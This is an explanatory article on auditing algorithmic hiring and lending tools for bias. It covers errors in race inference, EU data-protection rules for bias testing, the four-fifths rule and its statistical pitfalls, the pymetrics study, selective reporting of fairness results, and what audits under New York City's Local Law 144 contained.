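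$$0.8 \times 60\% + 0.2 \times 45\% = 57\%$$

$$0.8 \times 45\% + 0.2 \times 60\% = 48\%$$

The measured impact ratio is 48/57, or 0.84, when the true figure is 0.75. A tool that should fail the four-fifths rule therefore passes, even though the auditor labelled four out of five people correctly and made no arithmetic mistakes.

If a share $e$ of each group is misclassified as the other, the measured gap is $1-2e$ times the true gap. Here it shrinks from 15 points to 9. An error rate of just over 11% would be enough for this tool to pass. A larger sample would not help, because it would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong ratio.

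### When the errors exaggerate it

BISG's errors are not random, because where people live is related to both their race and their income. In the two-neighbourhood example, an auditor who knows only addresses would label everyone in the rich neighbourhood as group A and everyone in the poor one as group B. This mislabels 30% of each group, a higher error rate than in the hiring example. But the bank approves exactly those members of group B who live in the rich neighbourhood, and the auditor counts their approvals for group A. The measured approval rates are therefore 100% for group A and 0% for group B, a gap of 100 points instead of the true 40.

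Chen and colleagues also consider a bank that favours group B within each neighbourhood. It approves 70% of group A and 80% of group B in the rich neighbourhood, and 20% and 30% in the poor one. Overall it approves 55% of group A and 45% of group B, so its impact ratio is 0.82 and it passes. Under the auditor's labels, the overall rates become 73% and 27%, so the ratio drops to 0.37 and the bank appears to fail badly.

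They propose to skip the labels and use the probabilities directly. Someone with a 70% chance of belonging to group A counts as 0.7 of a person in group A and 0.3 of a person in group B. For the two banks, the gaps in percentage points are:

| | True gap | Gap using labels | Gap using probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank that looks only at income | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| Bank that favours group B within each neighbourhood | 10 | 46 | 18 |

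The weighted method is exactly right for the first bank and much closer for the second. Its error also has a single cause. Let $G$ be a person's true group, let $D=1$ if the bank approves them, and let $Z$ be the information used to guess the group. In a large sample, the error in the approval rate for group $g$ is

$$-\frac{E\left[\operatorname{Cov}(1_{G=g},\,D \mid Z)\right]}{P(G=g)}$$

The covariance is positive when members of the group are approved more often than others with the same address. The method then understates that group's approval rate, because it attributes some of the group's approvals to their neighbours. The error is zero if people at the same address have the same chance of approval whatever their race.

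The mortgage records include applicants' self-reported race, so Chen and colleagues could check both methods against the truth. Labels exaggerated the gap between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants. The weighted method understated it, because in most areas white applicants had higher approval rates than their Black or Hispanic neighbours. For Asian and Pacific Islander applicants, labels could overstate or understate the gap, depending on the threshold. A lower threshold reduced the exaggeration, but only because two opposite errors partly cancelled out, and an auditor can't count on that elsewhere. Reporting both estimates would give a more honest picture, though the true gap doesn't have to lie between them, and both are too high for the bank that favours group B.

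More recent work tries to avoid guessing any individual's race. *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021) uses *quantification*, which estimates how many members of a group are in a set without deciding who they are. In the hiring example, the tool selects 1,050 people, and the error-prone method labels 570 of them, or 54.3%, as group A. If the auditor knows that the method mislabels 20% of each group, the true share is (54.3 − 20)/(80 − 20), or 57.1%, which is 600 people. The same correction gives 400 group A members among the rejected applicants, so the auditor recovers group A's true selection rate of 60%.

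This kind of correction works if the error rates are the same for selected and rejected people. In the two neighbourhoods they are not, because the auditor mislabels every approved member of group B and no refused one. The auditor also needs a sample of people whose race is known to measure the error rates, so the method still requires some demographic data. Names and addresses would be of little use for estimating disability.

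### What the GDPR prohibits

In the EU, guessing someone's ethnicity raises much the same legal problem as asking. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, prohibits the use of *special category data* unless an exception applies. The term covers data "revealing racial or ethnic origin", political opinions, beliefs or trade union membership, as well as genetic data, health data, biometric data used to identify someone, and data about a person's sex life or sexual orientation. A surname alone is not special category data, but a bank that uses surnames to record each customer's likely ethnicity will find it hard to argue that the result is ordinary data.

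Sex and age are not on the list, so a bank can compare men and women using data it probably has, but it needs an exception to compare ethnic groups.

*GDPR Article 9*, a summary by the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, lists ten exceptions. One is explicit consent, which brings back the problem of people who don't answer. Another is "substantial public interest", which needs a basis in EU or national law, and the AI Act was meant to supply that basis.

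### From Article 10(5) to Article 4a

Article 10(5) of the original AI Act let providers of high-risk systems use special category data, exceptionally, where this was "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. It did not cover providers of systems outside the high-risk list. It also did not cover deployers, so an employer could not rely on it to check a hiring tool on its own applicants.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced Article 10(5) with a new Article 4a six days before Article 10(5) was due to apply. Article 4a has been in force since 27 July 2026, although most duties for high-risk systems start later. Without Article 4a, the delay in those duties would have left providers with no legal basis for testing their systems in preparation.

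The first paragraph of the new article keeps the permission for providers of high-risk systems. The second extends it to deployers of high-risk systems, and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. They may use the data only to address biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. The regulation gives the example of scoring tools that public authorities use to assess applications for permits or licences. The second paragraph states that it "does not create any obligation" to look for bias.

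Both paragraphs keep the strict-necessity test, and both add six conditions to the ordinary rules of the GDPR:

1. Other data, "including synthetic or anonymised data", would not be effective for finding and correcting the bias.
2. The organisation puts technical limits on re-use and applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes.
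3. It strictly controls and documents access, and only authorised people with a duty of confidentiality can see the data.
4. No other party receives the data or has access to it.
5. The organisation deletes the data when it has corrected the bias or when the retention period ends, whichever happens first.
6. Its records explain why it strictly needed this data and why other data would not have been enough.

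The first condition is easier to meet for some tests than others. A developer may be able to find a fault in a speech recogniser by testing it with artificial voices, but synthetic data cannot show how an employer's hiring tool treated real applicants.

The ban on sharing could be a serious obstacle. Read literally, the fourth condition stops an employer from sharing applicants' ethnicity with the provider, which would use it to correct its model. It may also stop the employer from giving the records to an independent auditor of the kind New York requires, although the employer could still share totals for each group.

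The deletion duty protects applicants but makes repeated testing harder. An employer that finds and corrects a bias in March has to delete the data. To check in September whether the correction still works, it has to collect the data again, and applicants can again decline to answer. If it finds no bias in March, it has to delete the data by the end of the retention period.

### Support and opposition

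The EU's data protection authorities supported the wider permission in principle but wanted tighter wording. The European Commission's November 2025 proposal had replaced "strictly necessary" with "necessary" for providers of high-risk systems and with "necessary and proportionate" for everyone else. In *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor asked lawmakers to restore "strictly necessary" for everyone. They accepted that undetected bias may do wider harm than the testing, and that no list of high-risk systems can be complete. But they wanted to limit the permission for other systems to cases where the risk from bias is "sufficiently serious".

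Lawmakers restored the strict test and added the example about permits, which the authorities had also requested. They did not add a separate threshold for seriousness, beyond the list of harms that the bias must be likely to cause.

Europe's equality bodies and human rights institutions took a similar position in a joint statement of March 2026, "generally" endorsing the expansion. They distinguished between collecting sensitive data to audit a system already in use and collecting it to develop a new one. They said both can be legitimate, but each needs its own justification, and without limits the law could make such collection normal without reducing bias. The statement is attached to *Inbreng College op mondeling overleg Omnibus Digitaal en Omnibus AI* (2026), a letter to the Dutch senate from the Dutch human rights institute, the College voor de Rechten van de Mens.

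Disability and digital rights groups were much more critical. In *A briefing explaining the AI omnibus deal and its proposed changes*, the European Disability Forum agrees that developers have to find and correct bias against disabled people. But it objects that organisations may now use disability data for this without consent, and largely decide for themselves when they need it and how much. Data for sign language or speech recognition can include a person's face, movements or voice, and the forum fears that companies will profit from it without paying the people who supplied it. The final text also does not exclude children's data from Article 4a, although, according to the briefing, more than 80 children's rights, family and mental health organisations and experts asked lawmakers to exclude it.

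*The AI Omnibus* (2026), a paper by European Digital Rights (EDRi), Amnesty International and other groups, argues that pseudonymisation is weak protection because AI tools can often match records to people. It also warns of a gap in oversight, since most of the AI Act's duties don't apply to systems outside the high-risk list. *AI Omnibus*, by the European Center for Not-for-profit Law (ECNL), adds that using sensitive data is only one of many ways to address algorithmic discrimination.

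ECNL is right that some remedies don't need demographic data. A company can remove an irrelevant question from an application form without knowing anyone's ethnicity. But it can't calculate an impact ratio by ethnicity without ethnicity data, so a rule that requires the ratio leaves the company little choice but to collect or estimate that data. The concern about oversight is harder to answer because, although data protection authorities can enforce Article 4a for every kind of system, the article doesn't require an organisation to tell them that it has started collecting. The organisation can keep its reasons in its own records until somebody asks for them.

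## How the unit of measurement decides the result

An employer that knows every applicant's race still has to decide which applications to count together. It could calculate one impact ratio for each job, one for the whole company, or one for all the companies that use the same tool. The same formula can give contradictory results depending on which grouping the employer chooses.

Take a company that is filling a warehouse job and an office job, and receives 100 applications from each of two groups for each job:

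| | Selected from group A | Selected from group B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 50 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 0.71 |
| Office job | 70 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.71 |
| Both jobs together | 120 of 200 | 120 of 200 | 1.00 |

Both jobs fail the four-fifths rule, but the company as a whole gets a perfect score because the disparities cancel out. Applicants from group A are still at a disadvantage when they apply for the warehouse job.

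Pooling can also create a disparity that neither job has. Suppose the company selects 60% of warehouse applicants and 20% of office applicants from each group. If 150 people in group A apply to the warehouse and 50 to the office, while 50 people in group B apply to the warehouse and 150 to the office, the company selects 100 of 200 people from group A and 60 of 200 from group B. The pooled ratio is 0.6, although the selection rate for each job is the same for both groups. The federal guidelines call for a separate comparison for each job, which would show a problem in the first example and none in the second.

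### Small jobs and noisy ratios

Splitting the data by job leaves fewer people in each comparison, and the four-fifths ratio does not adjust for sample size. If a tool selects 5 of 10 people from one group and 3 of 10 from another, the ratio is 0.6, which clearly fails the four-fifths rule. But picking 8 of the 20 people at random would produce a split at least this uneven about 65% of the time.

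If a tool selects 50% of one group of 10,000 people and 45% of another group of the same size, the ratio of the selection rates is 0.9 and the tool passes. Chance would almost never produce this gap, and closing it would mean selecting another 500 people from the group with the lower rate.

A common way to account for numbers is a z-test, which divides the gap in selection rates by the typical size of a gap that chance would produce. If the two groups have selection rates $s_1$ and $s_2$ and contain $n_1$ and $n_2$ people, and $\hat{p}$ is the selection rate for everyone together, then

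$$z = \frac{s_1 - s_2}{\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}}$$

By convention, a gap is statistically significant if $z$ is at least 1.96 in either direction. The comparison with ten people per group gives 0.9, and the one with 10,000 gives 7.1. The warehouse and office jobs each give 2.9, so chance is unlikely to explain those disparities.

*Modeling the Behavior of the 4/5ths Rule for Determining Adverse Impact* (Roth, Bobko and Switzer, 2006) found in computer simulations that the rule often signalled adverse impact when there was no underlying difference between the groups. These false alarms are more common for tools that select few people. With 100 applicants per group, an even-handed tool that selects half the applicants will fail the rule by chance about one time in ten. If it selects only 10%, it will fail more than half the time.

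*D-Hacking* (Black, Gillis and Hall, 2024) explains that courts usually want a disparity to be statistically significant as well as large. But the Supreme Court has declined to say how many standard deviations are enough, and judges decide case by case.

### The pymetrics study

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) applied both the four-fifths rule and the z-test to hiring data from pymetrics, a company that sold hiring algorithms to large employers. The data covered about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

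Applicants played 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks, processing speed and altruism. For each model, pymetrics collected game results from at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role, then trained the model to distinguish them from random people in its database. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and the researchers counted scores above 0.5 as a recommendation. On average, the models recommended 58.2% of applicants for a position, and employers were unlikely to consider the rest.

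Pymetrics also tried to remove bias from each model before clients used it. In an earlier study that it funded, outside researchers inspected seven models and confirmed that training constrained them to avoid adverse impact. The company's own researchers had published selection rates across all positions and found no disparity large enough to prompt scrutiny under US law.

Bommasani and colleagues got the same answer when they pooled the data. When they tested each position separately, they found many that failed:

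| | Pooled selection rate | Ratio to white rate | Positions tested | Failed both tests | Failed after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) |
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) |

The last column uses the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to account for the number of tests. A significance test at the usual 5% level will wrongly flag some even-handed models, and running hundreds of tests will produce more of these false alarms. The correction aims to keep false alarms to about 5% of the significant results. It ranks all $m$ results from smallest to largest p-value, which is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large. It then finds the highest rank $k$ whose p-value is at most $0.05k/m$,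 and treats only the results up to that rank as significant.

Whether a disparity in one job counts as statistically significant can therefore depend on how many other jobs the auditor tests. A disparity with a p-value of 0.03 is significant if an employer tests one job, but it could easily stop being significant after correcting for tests of 772 jobs. The researchers used the corrected figures for their main results, but they note that the uncorrected ones may matter just as much for enforcement, because the EEOC can choose which employers to investigate.

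The headline figure of 10.62% for Black applicants is a share of the 772 positions in that comparison. The researchers excluded positions where fewer than 30 applicants stated their race, so more than half of the 1,746 positions have no result.

Black applicants submitted 39,986 applications to the 82 positions with adverse impact, or 25.87% of all their applications. The share of Black applicants who applied to at least one of these positions was 30.70%. The share of applications is much larger than the share of positions because some jobs attract far more applicants. The difference is partly due to the test itself, because a gap of a given size is more likely to be statistically significant in a job with many applicants.

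If Black applicants to these positions had been recommended at the same rate as the most selected group, another 11,513 of their applications would have been recommended. This shortfall amounts to an average gap of about 29 percentage points, while the gap between Black and white applicants in the pooled data is less than six points.

Grouping the positions by occupation also hid most of the adverse impact. Across 34 management positions, the impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.87, yet about 15% of those positions had adverse impact after the correction. Architecture and engineering was the only occupation group where the ratio for Black or Asian applicants fell below 0.8.

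The result also depended on how the groups were defined. After the correction, only 17 positions had adverse impact against women and one against men. But when the researchers grouped applicants by both race and sex, positions with adverse impact against Black women received 43.8% of Black women's applications, and those with adverse impact against Black men received 35.4% of Black men's. Both figures are higher than the 25.87% for all Black applicants, perhaps because each group is now compared with the most successful of a larger number of groups.

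The researchers recommend that auditors measure each position separately, whereas official guidance on New York's law lets a vendor pool data from several employers. They compare pooling to judging a tool that recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses by its overall rates. The tool could recommend men and women at equal rates overall, but few people would call it fair.

### Counting by person across employers

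Bommasani and colleagues also examined the same person's outcomes at different companies. An applicant's game results stayed on file for 330 days, so a poor performance could affect every application for most of a year. In 42 cases, more than one company used the same model, and an applicant would get the same score from each.

Among people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation. If each decision were independent, with the average rejection rate of 41.8%, only about 3% would have received none. Among those who applied to ten positions, 4% received none, although this is only about 20 people.

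For comparison, the researchers used an earlier experiment in which 108 large US companies received 83,000 applications from fictional people. The number of applicants whom every company rejected was close to what independent decisions would produce. The comparison is imperfect because the experiment covered only entry-level jobs and measured whether employers contacted the applicant.

The researchers then had pymetrics run a sample of applicants through 495 models, and got results for 939 people. At least 52 models recommended each person, so nobody in the sample was unsuitable for every job. But applicants who chose at random from jobs related to those they had applied for would need 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions were independent.

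An impact ratio can't detect this problem, because the people every model rejects may not share a protected characteristic. A vendor's models could have a ratio of 1 for every job and still reject the same people for all of them.

### What the study leaves open

About 60% of applicants had no recorded race, partly because some employers did not let pymetrics ask. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they undercounted adverse impact, because they missed some affected applicants and could not test many positions. This is plausible for the total, but the ratio for any one position could be too high or too low if applicants who reported their race differed from those who did not.

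Only 16% of applicants were recorded as living in the United States, more than half gave no country, and the most common city was London. The study therefore applies an American test to many jobs that American law may not cover.

The study shows that the models recommended some groups less often, but not why. The researchers had no measure of how well applicants would have done the job, so they could not check whether a high score predicted good performance. They also did not know whom employers hired. Some clients sorted applicants into three or five categories instead of two, so the 0.5 cut-off did not always match how employers used the scores.

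These gaps would matter in court. In *Wards Cove*, a 1989 case about an Alaskan salmon cannery, the workers showed that nonwhite workers held a high share of cannery jobs and a low share of other jobs. The Supreme Court held that the workers also had to identify the particular hiring practice that caused the disparity. Results for one model and one job come closer to meeting that requirement than figures for a whole workforce.

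The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), the opinion that rejected the federal guidelines, would make disparate-impact cases harder for plaintiffs to win. It treats selection procedures as job-related unless they are irrational or arbitrary. It would also require plaintiffs to prove that an equally effective alternative would have less disparate impact. The pymetrics study has no evidence on either point. According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*, former equal employment officials object that the opinion relies heavily on a concurrence by Justice Antonin Scalia that no other justice joined.

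The job-by-job approach may also lose its federal backing. The EEOC projected in its agenda that it would issue a final rescission of much of the guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027. The National Law Review notes that this would not change how other agencies apply them.

### When software copies the rule

Engineers often calculate impact ratios with a software toolkit. In *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022) examined seven toolkits and found that six suggested a threshold of 80%. Together, the toolkits had at least 600,000 downloads.

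They trace the usual formula to a 2015 computer science paper. It divides the selection rate of a minority group by that of the majority group, and says that the data has disparate impact if the result is 0.8 or less. Watkins and colleagues identify several ways in which this departs from the federal rule:

- The guidelines say that agencies will "generally" regard a low ratio as evidence of adverse impact. In the formula, a low ratio is disparate impact, with no room for the employer's justification.
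- The guidelines cover employment, but the formula applies to any decision with a favourable outcome.
- The guidelines compare every group with the most selected group, whereas the formula compares a minority with the majority.

The choice of comparison group can reverse the result. Suppose a tool selects 40% of the majority and 60% of the minority. The formula divides the minority rate by the majority rate, which gives 1.5, so the tool passes. Under the guidelines, 40% is divided by 60%, which gives 0.67, so the tool fails.

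The result also depends on whether the programmer counts approvals or refusals. If a bank approves 98% of one group and 90% of another, the ratio of approval rates is 0.92. But it refuses 2% of the first group and 10% of the second, so people in the second group are five times as likely to be refused.

Some toolkits departed further from the original rule. Aequitas applied a range of 0.8 to 1.25 to other metrics, including false positive rates. The documentation for pymetrics' own audit-AI toolkit described 0.80 as "the legal requirement enforced by the EEOC". Microsoft's Fairlearn avoided suggesting a threshold, but Watkins and colleagues found a data scientist who looked for one there and, finding none, took 80% from another toolkit.

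A toolkit calculates its results from whatever data it receives, but a court might not accept that data as the right population. The guidelines (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024) allow a smaller gap to count as adverse impact if the employer's conduct discouraged people of a particular race or sex from applying, and people who never applied are not in the file the engineer uploads.

Watkins and colleagues conclude that the software's metric is irrelevant to whether a court finds disparate impact. Their conclusion may be too strong, since Black and colleagues note that several courts have adopted the four-fifths rule. An engineer can reasonably use the ratio to decide which jobs need a closer look, but a label such as "disparate impact: pass" gives the ratio a legal meaning it doesn't have.

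### Choosing the figure that passes

A company can also measure a tool in several ways and publish the best result. Black and colleagues call this *discrimination hacking*, or d-hacking, after p-hacking, in which researchers reanalyse their data until something looks statistically significant. D-hacking can be deliberate, but a team can also do it by accident if it compares many models and picks whichever looks fairest.

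The choice of reporting period alone can determine whether a tool passes. With 100 applicants from each group, a tool with true selection rates of 60% and 45% should fail the four-fifths rule but passes by chance about one time in three. If an employer has that many applicants every month and can choose which of the past twelve months to report, there is about a 99% chance that at least one month passes.

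Black and colleagues tested the effect of choosing a sample. They used mortgage data from Boston and trained four types of model to reduce the gap in selection rates between men and women. Developers normally train a model on part of their data and test it on the rest, so the researchers divided the data at random in ten different ways. This table shows each model's average gap, and its gap in the division that was most flattering to logistic regression, a simple statistical model:

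| | Average gap over ten divisions | Gap in the selected division |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 10.6% | 12.8% |
| Logistic regression | 20.1% | 6.7% |
| Random forest | 9.5% | 10.9% |
| Support vector machine | 9.0% | 8.4% |

Logistic regression was the least fair model on average, by a factor of about two, but it appeared to be the fairest in the selected division. On a German credit dataset, the same model's gap averaged 9.2% but was only 0.8% in its best division. That example is weaker evidence of a bad choice, because all four models had similar averages.

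Choosing a convenient place to test can have the same effect. The gap for logistic regression was 8.7% when the researchers trained and tested the models on one county in Boston, but rose to 30.6% when they applied those models to a more rural area nearby. On census income data, the support vector machine had the smallest gap of the four models in California, at 3.3%, but in Tennessee its gap was 11.5% and logistic regression had the smallest.

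Black and colleagues recommend that developers repeat fairness tests on different samples and report the uncertainty, as they often do for accuracy. Companies could also register their method in advance and keep a record of every analysis they run. A regulator could also test models on data that the company has never seen. Courts have long made plaintiffs show that a disparity is not due to chance in the sample, and Black and colleagues argue that companies that say a model is fair should have to show the same about their results.

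Another option is to report the results of many reasonable choices together. *One Model Many Scores* (Simson, Pfisterer and Kern, 2024) proposes this approach, called *multiverse analysis*, to prevent selective reporting. For pymetrics, such a report would have shown both the pooled ratio of 0.90 for Black applicants and the 82 positions with adverse impact.

Registering a method in advance would not have exposed those positions if the method was to pool every job. A vendor could commit to pooling, follow its plan exactly and publish a passing ratio every year. To prevent this, the rule has to specify whether the ratio applies to a job, an employer or a vendor, and what happens when a job has too few applicants to test.

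## What New York City's bias audit law produced

New York City's Local Law 144 lets auditors pool data from different jobs and employers, so it doesn't fix the unit of measurement. Most of its other requirements are precise. It specifies the groups, the formulas and the deadline, and it requires employers to publish the results, so outsiders can examine them. Academics, civil liberties groups and the state's auditors have studied which employers published results, what the audits contained and how the city enforced the law.

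### What the law requires

The law covers software that gives job candidates, or employees seeking promotion, a score, category, ranking or recommendation. Under the rules of the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, a computer must have determined at least some of the inputs and their relative importance, and the tool's output must dominate the decision. The law therefore excludes points systems in which a recruiter set every weight by hand and software that only transcribes interviews.

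The city also defines what makes an auditor independent. The auditor can't have helped to build, sell or use the tool. During the audit, the auditor also can't have a job with the employer or the vendor, or a financial stake in either.

If the tool selects candidates or sorts them into categories, the audit compares selection rates. If it scores them, the audit compares "scoring rates", the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample. A full audit has 23 impact ratios, one for each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two.

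The employer then posts a summary in the jobs section of its website. The summary lists the source of the data, the number of people in each group, the rates and ratios, the number of people whose group is unknown, and the date the employer began using the tool. The employer's notice to candidates must explain how to request an alternative process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum for the impact ratios that employers must publish. In one of the city's worked examples, a tool scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". Only 3 of the 12 Asian women (25%) score above the median, compared with 75% of applicants in the highest-scoring groups, so their impact ratio is 0.33. An employer that published this result would comply with Local Law 144, although it could still face a claim under ordinary discrimination law. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues,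 2024) explains the reasoning that applicants who can see the ratios can avoid biased tools, and employers who have to publish them will want fairer ones.

The same example includes only four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men, so moving one of them across the median would change the group's scoring rate by 25 percentage points. The auditor can't leave them out because the city exempts only groups that make up less than 2% of the data, and four out of 168 is 2.4%. In an audit of a million applications, the auditor could leave out a group of 19,000. The exemption is supposed to deal with unreliable ratios, but reliability depends on the number of people in a group, not their share of the total.

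### What the median can hide

For scoring tools, the city first proposed comparing the groups' average scores, then switched to the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) criticised both versions in their paper *Local Law 144* before the law took effect. They worked for Holistic AI, which later performed many of the audits.

Using the median amounts to testing a cut-off that half the candidates pass, and a popular employer may interview far fewer. In one of Filippi and colleagues' constructed examples, two groups have the same average score of 50, but the scores of group B are more spread out. If both groups are the same size and their scores follow bell curves with standard deviations of 8 and 12, the results are:

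| Cut-off | Group A passes | Group B passes | Lower impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 89% | 80% | 0.89 (group B) |
| 50 (the median) | 50% | 50% | 1.00 |
| 60 | 11% | 20% | 0.52 (group A) |
| 70 | 0.6% | 4.8% | 0.13 (group A) |

The audit would report 1.00, but an employer that interviewed only people who scored above 60 would select people from group B at almost twice the rate of group A. The old metric wouldn't show this difference either, because the groups' averages are equal.

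Filippi and colleagues propose two metrics that cover every cut-off. Let $R_g(p)$ be the impact ratio for group $g$ when the employer rejects a share $p$ of all candidates. The city's metric is $R_g(0.5)$. The first alternative is the average ratio,

$$\int_0^1 R_g(p)\,dp$$

and the second is the share of cut-offs at which the ratio is at least 0.8. Both can give more weight to the cut-offs that employers are likely to use.

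They also tested the city's metric on real scores for 77,460 candidates from a recruitment company. The company had ten models and used a cut-off of 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. Checking each model for sex and ethnicity gave 20 cases. In 16 of them, the same groups fell below 0.8 at the median and at the company's real cut-off. In three, a group's ratio was below 0.8 at the real cut-off but not at the median. For candidates of two or more ethnicities, one model had a ratio of 0.85 at the median and 0.75 at the real cut-off. In another of the three, the ratios for Black candidates were nearly equal, at 0.80 and 0.79. In the remaining case, the median was the stricter test.

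So the median was usually a fair guide for this company, but the company's cut-off was in the middle of the scale. The constructed example suggests that the errors get worse when employers are more selective. Filippi and colleagues accept that an auditor who knows the real cut-off should use it. A vendor whose customers use different cut-offs needs a metric that covers the whole range more than such an auditor does.

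### Employers that published nothing

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search the websites of 391 employers to find out how many had complied. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined job seeker might. The researchers checked what the students found, and Consumer Reports emailed the employers to ask whether anything was missing.

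| | Employers | Audit reports | Notices to candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both documents. Each employer decides whether the law applies to it, so the data can't show that about 95% of employers were breaking the law. An employer that gives a model's score more weight than anything else has to publish an audit. Another employer could buy the same model from the same vendor and not have to publish one, because it says that its recruiters give more weight to the CV. Applicants can't see how much weight an employer gives the score, and they have no formal way to challenge its decision about whether the law applies. Fisher Phillips, an employment law firm, describes this as a loophole that leaves employers outside the law as long as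 human managers play the predominant role.

An employer with no audit on its website might not use such a tool, might not know about the law, or might have decided that its tool is exempt. It might be waiting for an auditor or keeping a completed audit private. It could also have emailed its notices, or posted everything where the students didn't look. Only some of these are violations. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", meaning that nobody outside the company can tell whether the lack of an audit breaks the law. Researchers can count the employers that have complied, but they don't know how many were required to.

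The replies to the emails show how much depends on the employer's own reading of the law. Of the 26 employers that answered, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) also found that some employers avoided the tools altogether, even though nobody was enforcing the law. Another employer in the Cornell study posted an audit with a long disclaimer that its tool was not covered.

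The missing audits may also have worse results than the published ones. In a companion study, auditors told researchers that many, and perhaps most, of the tools on the market fail the four-fifths rule. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues know of one employer that took down a report with ratios below 0.8, though the employer may have stopped using the tool.

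Employers have a financial reason to withhold a bad result. A low ratio on a public website is evidence that a regulator or a rejected applicant could use in a discrimination case. The maximum penalty under Local Law 144 is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 for a violation that lasts a year, and a discrimination case could cost much more. The law doesn't specify whether a violation is one tool, one job posting or one applicant, so employers can't easily estimate the risk of not publishing.

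Of the 386 impact ratios in the reports that Wright and colleagues collected, only nine were below 0.8. The tools may have mostly produced similar results across groups, or employers may have mostly published favorable results.

### What the published audits contained

By early November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had assembled a larger collection of 44 reports, containing 116 audits, from 31 organisations. This took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central list. Some employers had replaced the old audit with a new one at the same web address, so the first year's results were lost to anyone who hadn't saved them.

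In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. Much of the gap between this figure and nine in 386 comes from counting audits instead of ratios. In a full audit, 20 of the 23 ratios can fall below 1, since the highest group in each of the three comparisons always gets exactly 1. If each of the 20 had a 9-in-386 chance of being below 0.8, independently of the others, about 38% of audits would include at least one such ratio. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together. Many of the groups in those comparisons are small, so the 53% is not an estimate of how many tools discriminate.

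In the audits, 54% had at least one ratio above 1, which can't happen under the city's formula because it divides each group's rate by the highest rate. Most of these were DCI Consulting Group's audits of tools from the vendor HireVue. Because of how DCI combined data, the comparison group sometimes did not have the highest rate. In another audit, the auditor appears to have excluded groups that made up less than 2% of the data when finding the highest rate.

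The city's rule lets auditors leave very small groups out of the ratios but doesn't specify whether those groups can still count as the most selected group, which can change the results. Suppose a tool selects 60% of a very small group, 50% of a large group and 45% of a third. If the small group counts as the most selected, the third group's ratio is 45/60, or 0.75. If it doesn't, the third group's ratio is 45/50, or 0.9, and the small group's ratio is 1.2.

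About 16% of the reports used test data instead of records of real applicants. In some of these, the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random number function in Python. If scores are random and the sample is large enough, about half of each group will score above the median, so the ratios between groups' rates will be close to 1 whatever the real tool does. Another report used test data that gave every group exactly the same selection rate. The city requires employers to explain how they obtained their test data but doesn't require the data to resemble real applicants.

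Even when an audit used real data, a reader often couldn't tell how much of it came from the employer that posted the audit, because auditors can pool records from several employers. Gerchick and colleagues found identical figures in different companies' reports and think that audits posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington probably shared some analysis. This may be lawful, since the city allows employers to share an audit if each contributes its data. But an applicant who reads JetBlue's audit will probably assume that it describes hiring at JetBlue.

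In 86% of the audits, the researchers could not find the date the employer began using the tool, which the law requires. In 62%, they could not find the job the tool was used for, though the law does not require this. The yearly deadline had mixed results. The researchers found 2024 successors to 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, and some of these seemed to use data from the same period as the earlier reports.

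Companies still drew strong conclusions from their audits. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", in a public report that did not give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor stated whether tools had "passed", even when it had no demographic data on the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool.

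### How far missing data can move a ratio

In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing, and the published ratios leave those applicants out. In several audits, they outnumbered the applicants whose race and sex were known.

Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much difference these people could make. Suppose an audit has $n$ known applicants from a group, the tool selected $s$ of them, and another $x$ applicants are unknown. At one extreme, all the unknown applicants belong to the group and the tool rejected every one. At the other, they all belong to the group and the tool selected every one. The group's true selection rate must therefore satisfy

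$$\frac{s}{n+x} \;\le\; \text{selection rate} \;\le\; \frac{s+x}{n+x}$$

Dividing both ends by the comparison group's rate gives a range for the impact ratio.

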